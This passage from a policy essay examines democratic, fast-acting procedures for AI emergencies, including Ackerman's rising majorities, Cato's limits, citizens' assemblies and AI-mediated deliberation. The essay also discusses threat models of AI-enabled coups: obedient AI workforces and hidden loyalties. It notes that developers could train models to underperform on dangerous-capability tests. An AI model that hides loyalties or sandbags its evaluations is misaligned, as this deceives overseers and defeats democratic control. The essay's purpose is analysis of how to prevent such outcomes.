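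A friendly evaluator is nearly as useful to a company as a friendly regulator. Sacks claims that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and Townhall notes that Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, funds many AI safety groups. It isn't clear that Anthropic would have chosen METR's finding that its progress had roughly doubled, but Anthropic did decide which evidence the public could see. The framework would bar evaluators with a financial interest in a developer and could assign evaluators at random. It is less specific about evaluators whose donors own shares in a developer, though evaluators might have to disclose their funding.

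Security restrictions can shut competitors out of a market even when no law mentions competition. When the Commerce Department eased its June order, it let trusted users back first. A bank in that group could search its software for flaws with a tool that a smaller bank outside it could not use. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that the government resolved the matter through informal negotiations. Such negotiations favor companies that can send technical staff to Washington over a weekend. A ten-person startup under the same order might have gone out of business before officials responded to it.

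The order also hurt Anthropic, an incumbent, more than anyone else. Incumbents gain from such restrictions only when they influence how officials use them, so punishing a company the government dislikes weakens the theory that officials work for the industry. It also raises a different worry, that companies will stay on good terms with the president to keep their products on sale.

### When the state needs its suppliers

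Governments can become dependent on a few developers without passing any rule. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's models run on classified networks through partners such as Palantir. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in early 2026, OpenAI announced within a day that it had its own agreement for classified work.

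That switch suggests that officials could replace one supplier, which is some protection against dependence, but they could not have replaced all four. A state that skips deliberation because AI is urgent will want the best models quickly, and very few companies can supply them.

Depending on a company is a greater problem when the government supervises it than when the government buys from it. The promises that got Fable 5 back on sale included staff and computing power for the government's testers. This probably improved the tests, but it also meant that a supervised company supplied some of its supervisors' resources. Congress could solve this by funding the testers itself, which would cost little compared with the Pentagon contracts.

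### Davidson on seizing power

Gultasli's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* includes an interview in which Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, estimates a roughly 50% chance that AI will start improving itself in a runaway loop within five years. Davidson worries most about improvements in software, because a company could improve its algorithms very quickly without outsiders noticing, whereas new data centres take years to build and are visible to everyone.

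A leading AI company might keep its best systems to itself, either to build better ones and pull further ahead or because they are good at hacking. A few hundred or a few thousand people might then control a technology that most citizens barely know about.

Davidson next argues that would-be dictators have always needed officials and soldiers, who can refuse to carry out orders. Developers could build AI systems for "complete obedience", giving a president or chief executive a huge workforce that never refused an order. In South Korea, martial law failed partly because security forces hesitated, which obedient AI systems would not have done.

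In their 2025 paper *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar named three dangers. Developers might make AI systems openly loyal to one leader, give them loyalties that nobody else could detect, or let a few people have sole use of the capabilities that would make a coup possible. They recommend rules against AI systems helping with a coup, inspections for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems so that no single group has them to itself.

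Amodei shares part of this fear and worries about drone armies with too few "fingers on the button". According to Infobae's *Ceder la gobernanza a la IA es una mala idea* (2026), he also wrote in November 2026 that defenders of autocrats had praised their speed since antiquity, and that nobody should trade legitimacy for efficiency even if those defenders were right. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, replies that nobody voted for what Amodei's company is trying to build.

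Davidson puts the chance of rapid self-improvement at about 50%, since it may run into bottlenecks. The chance of a coup must be much lower, because later steps in his scenario could also fail. Rival companies may stay close behind, and governments still rely on human soldiers. But the scenario could begin legally. An emergency order that confined the most capable model to one agency or company, perhaps for good security reasons, would create the sole access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. A legislature could attach conditions, such as giving the courts' experts and the opposition the same access, but it is less likely to think of them if it has to act overnight.

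### Evidence of entrenchment

Two versions of the capture charge predict opposite behaviour. Incumbents who want to keep rivals out should support strict rules and oppose exemptions for small firms, while those who want to avoid regulation should support voluntary promises and fight binding laws. Anyone who counts both behaviours as proof of capture has a theory that no evidence could contradict. The table lists findings that would help settle each part of the charge.

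| Way of gaining | Would show entrenchment | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | Drafts lose penalties after private meetings, while outsiders' objections change nothing | Legislators adopt terms that the largest companies opposed |
| Compliance costs | Companies stop growing just below a threshold, or sell themselves to larger ones | Newcomers cross it at the same rate as before |
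| Licences and restrictions | Officials approve incumbents' models faster than similar ones from newcomers | Officials block an incumbent's model on published evidence |
| Dependence | Agencies cannot test or replace a supplier's models without its help | Agencies switch suppliers, and Congress pays for testing |

Some evidence already fits the fear of weak regulation better than LeCun's fear of strict regulation. The accord had no penalties or deadlines, and most large developers have fought at least some binding rules. It is too early to judge the effect of thresholds, because SB 53 took effect only in January 2026 and New York's law takes effect a year later. Researchers could compare companies just above and just below $500 million in revenue, though there may be too few of them for a reliable result.

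They would also need to allow for concentration that has nothing to do with the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic came to dominate the industry's revenue without any federal licence, probably because frontier models cost so much to build. Their share could keep rising whether or not Congress passes a law, so a rise after a law passes wouldn't show that the law caused it.

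## Procedures that are both quick and democratic

If legislators settle the rules before a crisis, they can consult widely, and officials can still act quickly during the crisis and depend less on companies. If that works, a government does not always have to choose between speed and participation.

### Deliberation in advance

Elaine Scarry, a professor of English at Harvard, argues in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) that governments mislead people by suggesting that modern life moves too fast for them to keep thinking. She told Boston Review that people can deliberate beforehand and build the results into protocols and laws, which "allows us to act very quickly".

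Frykholm's (2012) review of the book describes Scarry's four main examples. People who have trained in cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) don't have to work out what to do when someone's heart stops, and the more people train, the more likely it is that one of them will be nearby. In mutual aid contracts, communities agree in advance who will do what in a fire or flood. Switzerland built fallout shelters for its whole population and practises using them. The fourth is the American constitution's rules on going to war, which make the country stop and debate first.

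The war rules also show that a procedure on paper does little if nobody insists on it. Hadfield (2011), another reviewer, notes Scarry's complaint that countries with nuclear weapons have left their use to presidents and prime ministers, without asking legislators or citizens. Scarry's answer is practice, since she thinks every peacetime debate in Congress, however trivial, is a rehearsal for the debate over war.

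CPR also works because hearts fail in much the same way each time, whereas nobody knows what the next AI emergency will look like. Legislators can still decide in advance who may halt an AI system, for how long, whom that person must tell, and who can overrule the decision.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, worked out such rules in detail after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Under the plan in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the executive could use emergency powers without the legislature's approval for one week, or for two if it was not sitting. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two-month extension would need 60% of the votes, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%.

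Here is how an emergency might proceed in a chamber of 100 members. The last vote comes from Ackerman, and the dates and other votes are invented.

| Date | Votes needed | Votes for and against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | None | None | The president acts alone |
| 8 January | 51 | 92–8 | Powers continue to 8 March |
| 8 March | 60 | 84–16 | Powers continue to 8 May |
| 8 May | 70 | 81–19 | Powers continue to 8 July |
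| 8 July | 80 | 79–21 | The emergency ends |

Ending the emergency would take 50 members in January but only 21 by July. Ackerman expects nearly everyone to vote yes in the first frightened weeks, and he doesn't mind. Members who have already supported the emergency two or three times can vote to end it without looking weak. A president who knows he will need the opposition's votes in a few months also has a reason to use his powers carefully from the start.

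After an emergency ended, the majority required to declare another would fall in the same steps, so a president couldn't avoid the 80% rule by declaring a new emergency the next day.

Members also need to know what they are voting on. Many did not when they renewed the Patriot Act's surveillance powers. Ackerman would give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency. The executive would have to show these committees all its documents immediately, and the committees would report to the other members before each vote, in secret if necessary. An opposition-led inquest would publish its findings within a year of the emergency's end.

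This is a much stronger sunset clause than the usual kind, which lets a simple majority renew a power indefinitely. The length of the sunset period also matters. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows 512-fold in three years but only about 1.4-fold in two months. A law that suits the models on sale when it passes may therefore not suit any on sale three years later.

Ackerman designed his plan for occasional terrorist attacks, which he says do not threaten the survival of a Western democracy. A dangerous AI capability might still exist after Congress no longer had the votes to extend the emergency powers. That would be a serious flaw if those powers were the only way to control it, but Congress could pass an ordinary law in the meantime. From May in the example, extending the powers would take more votes than passing an ordinary bill, even one that had to overcome a filibuster,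 so anyone who wanted the controls to last would have a reason to write that bill.

In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, the constitutional lawyers Tribe and Gudridge call Ackerman's plan brave but are not persuaded by it. Ackerman himself raises a good objection, that officials with emergency procedures will start using them for "middling crises". He answers that the alternative, in which judges improvise and repent later, suited a country that had a serious emergency only once or twice in a lifetime.

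### Do written rules restrain overreaction?

Another argument for writing emergency rules into a constitution is that people may regret what they do after a shock. Frightened citizens demand drastic measures, and politicians who want to keep their jobs supply them. People who foresee this can bind themselves while they are calm, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens.

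About nine in ten countries now have such provisions. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that countries without any are more likely to declare an emergency, other things being equal, which supports the argument. But they also found that governments declare more emergencies where the constitution makes it easy. So written rules help only if they are demanding, and even then some governments break them and declare emergencies unlawfully.

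In its October 2026 essay on emergency powers, the Cato Institute applied the same idea to AI and set out four limits:

- **Trigger:** a governor could declare an AI emergency only on objective, verifiable findings, for example from a technical body independent of the company whose system was involved.
- **Approval:** the declaration would lapse after a short time, such as 14 days, unless the legislature ratified it.
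- **Duration:** each renewal would need a fresh vote and fresh evidence.
- **Scope:** the law would list the powers available for AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping, such as commandeering property.

The essay cites the pandemic as a warning about when to limit emergency powers. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless legislators extended them. Both changes came after governors had used the powers and opinions about them had divided by party.

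The trigger is the hardest of the four limits to get right. It would stop a governor from acting on public anxiety or a company's unchecked warning, but it would also delay a governor who had a true warning from the only people able to see the danger. A technical body could address this problem by having staff inside the companies before anything went wrong, as Amodei has proposed for outside evaluators.

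Neither Ackerman's plan nor Cato's would have applied to the June order against Fable 5, because the commerce secretary never declared an emergency. If legislators want a vote on such orders, they should make any order halting an AI model lapse after a week or two unless they approve it, even without a declared emergency. With Ackerman's one-week limit, that rule would have given Congress until 19 June to approve the Fable 5 order.

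### The Cambridge board

In 1976 Harvard planned a new laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. Some biologists feared that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings, and in July the city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) complied.

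The city manager then appointed a review board of fewer than ten residents. They included a nurse, a structural engineer and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business, and none of them did recombinant DNA research. From late August they met about twice a week, questioned scientists on both sides, and held one session like a trial so that the scientists could challenge each other. The council extended the halt while the board worked.

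On 5 January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the new federal guidelines, with extra precautions. The city would have its own biohazards committee, laboratories would monitor the bacteria and their workers' health, and the most dangerous class of experiment would remain banned. The council made these recommendations law in February, seven months after the halt began.

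The residents had learned enough in four months to write conditions that scientists could work under, and elected councillors made the final decision. The outbreak some people feared never happened, though that does not prove the precautions were needed. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Clear local rules may have reassured investors, but having Harvard and MIT nearby probably mattered much more.

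Several things made the board's task easier than a similar one on AI would be:

- Cambridge could regulate the risk because the laboratories were buildings inside the city. People anywhere can use an AI model, and its developer can move.
- The halt was cheap. Harvard had not yet built its laboratory, and research elsewhere continued.
- Federal guidelines already existed, so the board only had to decide what to add.
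- The scientists who disagreed were mostly academics who could speak freely. AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own models.

A city could still copy the method for something within its borders, such as a data centre or an AI system that its police use. A national board on frontier models would need the power to demand documents and a legislature willing to pause development for several months.

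### Citizens' assemblies on AI

A citizens' assembly has a similar purpose, but its organisers choose members by lottery so that the group resembles the population. Assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026, *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*). Governments have already used several similar bodies for questions about AI.

| Body | Members | Time in session | What the government did |
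|---|---|---|---|
| British citizens' juries on explaining AI decisions, 2019 | 36, in two juries | Five days each | The data protection regulator used the findings in its 2020 guidance |
| Belgian citizens' panel on AI, 2024 | 60 | Three weekends over about two months | Received the recommendations, which did not bind it |
| Taiwanese online assembly on deepfakes and fraud, 2024 | About 450 | One day | Passed a law against online fraud within four months |

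None of these took long, but the Belgian panel met too late to influence the most important law on its subject. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act two months before the panel's first weekend, and the European Parliament approved it before the panel's last.

Taiwan's digital ministry did better because it asked about something it was about to legislate on. It texted about 200,000 randomly chosen people and selected a balanced group from those who volunteered. They discussed the problem online in groups of about ten and supported making platforms check who was paying for advertisements. The law passed in July 2024 requires this. The ministry was already working on the problem, so the assembly probably did more to strengthen the law than to bring it about. An assembly on whether to halt a profitable model would also face much more opposition, since nobody campaigns in favour of fraud.

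Lobbyists can't cultivate members of an assembly years in advance, because nobody knows who they will be. The organisers are a better target, since they choose the question, the experts and the briefing papers. A company that supplied all the technical witnesses could influence the result without lobbying any member. Lafont objects to small groups because everyone else would have to defer to them blindly. That objection applies whenever an assembly's decision binds the public, but it has little force against an assembly that advises a legislature.

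### AI-assisted deliberation

Assemblies are slow to set up and hard to enlarge, partly because they need trained facilitators. Public consultations can take much longer. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, cite an American effort to decide fairly who should receive donated kidneys. Patients and doctors widely praised the result, but it took 20 years.

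Tessler and several of these colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, had earlier built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in five steps:

1. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of statements that the group might share.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system counts the predicted rankings like votes.
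4. The members rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system revises the statement, and the members choose again.

A round takes about 15 minutes. The system writes a statement in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. The original experiments, published in *Science* in 2024, had 5,734 participants. Groups preferred the system's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. They were also less divided afterwards, and the results held up in a sample chosen to represent the British population.

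A preference of 56% is modest, so the main advantage is speed. Agreeing on a statement is also easier than agreeing on a policy, because vague wording can satisfy everyone. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they had AI agents representing simulated people draft rules for swarms of AI agents. In all 1,000 discussions, the agents agreed at the earliest opportunity. Anthis and colleagues therefore made them divide a fixed budget among four priorities to force trade-offs.

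They then tested three ways of dividing such a budget with 746 Americans, who tried each one. Direct discussion was best liked.

| Method | What the person did | Average satisfaction, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argued with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| Agent representative | Gave an agent an interview, and it argued on their behalf | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one model, which wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |

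The paper's summary reports that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, but that figure comes from a longer questionnaire. On the ten-point scale, they closed about half of the gap. Each participant in direct discussion was also the only human present, so it was not a meeting of citizens. Participants split evenly when asked to compare an agent with a discussion among real people.

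In 5,947 further discussions among simulated people, agents had more influence over the budget if they spoke later, or if their instructions told them to write longer messages or to cooperate less. Influence also varied by model, and agents based on Anthropic's Claude moved the result most. Four in five participants were at least moderately worried that someone could manipulate such a system. If a government used one to consult the public about AI regulation, the companies facing regulation might supply both the mediator and the representatives. Publicly run models would reduce this risk, as would having several companies' models argue the same case.

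Enríquez and colleagues favour using AI in deliberation, but object to having it do people's thinking for them. They want it to summarise, translate and moderate, so that people can reach the arguments with less effort and still spend at least as much time considering them. They also warn that users may prefer agreement to being challenged. If so, satisfaction scores are a poor test of deliberation, and the 746 people's ratings are weak evidence of whether their budgets were wise.

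The experiments offer a little evidence on what people lose when an agent argues for them. Participants shifted their own preferred budgets by 15.4 percentage points on average after arguing in person and by 13.9 points when an agent argued for them, which is only about a tenth less. But people often give different answers when asked the same question twice, so some of the movement in both cases was probably noise, and the real loss could be larger.

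The objection is convincing that deliberation takes many hours of thought, but much less convincing that it must take months. The Belgian panel spread six days of discussion over about two months. A government that kept a list of willing citizens, a trained staff and briefing papers ready could hold the same six days in one week. Members would have just as much discussion, but would lose the time between weekends when they might talk to friends or reconsider.

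### Triggers agreed in advance

Legislators can also make a decision in advance and have it take effect when a measurable event occurs. American stock exchanges already have such a rule. If the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, trading stops for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Regulators approved the rule years before March 2020, when it halted trading four times without anyone having to persuade an official that a panic had started.

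Unlike a share index, a model's ability to attack a power grid has no single number that everyone sees at the same moment. Companies will help to write any test of that ability, and they could train models to do badly on it. Even an honest test's flags will often be wrong if dangerous models are rare. If 20 models in 1,000 are dangerous, a test that catches 90% of them and also flags 10% of the safe ones will flag 18 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, so only about 16% of flagged models will be dangerous. A trigger should therefore start a short halt and a closer look, and a permanent ban should need a separate decision.

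In a research note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that the United States commit in advance to halt frontier AI development for one month when AI is about to start improving explosively. A panel of experts would decide when that point had come, guided by technical benchmarks and economic indicators. During the month, the United States would host a convention to draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the protection of democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police, and the rights of AI systems. Other countries could send delegates if they halted their own development and let others verify that they had.

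MacAskill thinks a month is short enough for a leading country to accept, and that political leaders will take the danger more seriously once it is plainly close. He concedes the plan fails if AI takes off within days, or if the leading country is only a few months ahead. The plan might also produce treaties that the United States has no need to obey. He calls the note a work in progress that he does not plan to pursue, and Forethought says it is unclear whether enforcement would work.

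MacAskill compares the convention to the United Nations Charter, which the United States largely wrote. The conference that finished the charter in 1945 took two months, even though the major powers had prepared a draft the previous autumn. The convention could therefore plausibly cover half a dozen subjects in a month only if diplomats arrived with most of the text written. He expects that knowing the convention was coming would prompt this preparation.

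The plan is weak as a democratic procedure at both its start and its end. Experts would decide when it began, and MacAskill expects the United States, for the sake of feasibility, to be "calling the shots" on the treaties. Legislatures could partly fix this. Congress could debate and enact the trigger, and extend the halt until the participating countries had voted on the treaties. The US Senate, which approves treaties by a two-thirds vote, approved the UN Charter by 89 to 2 about a month after the conference ended, but a treaty limiting American AI companies would be harder to pass.

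### How quickly each could act

| Procedure | Time from alarm to action | Who authorises it | Easiest route to capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackerman's plan | Same day, with a vote within two weeks | The legislature, by rising majorities | Companies that hold the evidence |
| Cato's limits | Hours, with a vote in about 14 days | A state legislature | Appointments to the technical body |
| Cambridge board | A halt at once, and a law in seven months | An elected council | The experts it hears |
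| Citizens' assembly | A day to two months, once organised | The government that asked for advice | Choice of question and witnesses |
| AI-assisted deliberation | Minutes per question | Nobody yet | The supplier of the model |
| Agreed trigger | Hours to days | Legislators, in advance | The design of the test |
| One-month convention | A month, plus votes on the treaties | Each country's legislature, if it ratifies | The host country |

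Only the time a procedure takes after the alarm matters to the urgency argument. In the earlier example of a close danger, the shortcut was better than a three-month public procedure unless a lasting wrong decision was more than about 1.4 times as bad as the harm. If legislators have done most of the thinking beforehand and need only one week after the alarm, the chance of harm while they decide falls from about 14% to about 1.2%. With the same error rates, the shortcut is then better only if a lasting wrong decision is less than about 0.12 times as bad as the harm.

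That result holds only if a week-long procedure is as reliable as a three-month one, which is plausible only for questions that legislators have already studied. It also leaves out the time needed to set up the procedure. Ackerman's higher majorities would be secure only in the Constitution, which takes years to amend, because a later Congress could repeal an ordinary statute. Cato's limits, a statutory trigger or a standing assembly would need only an ordinary law, which can pass within a year.
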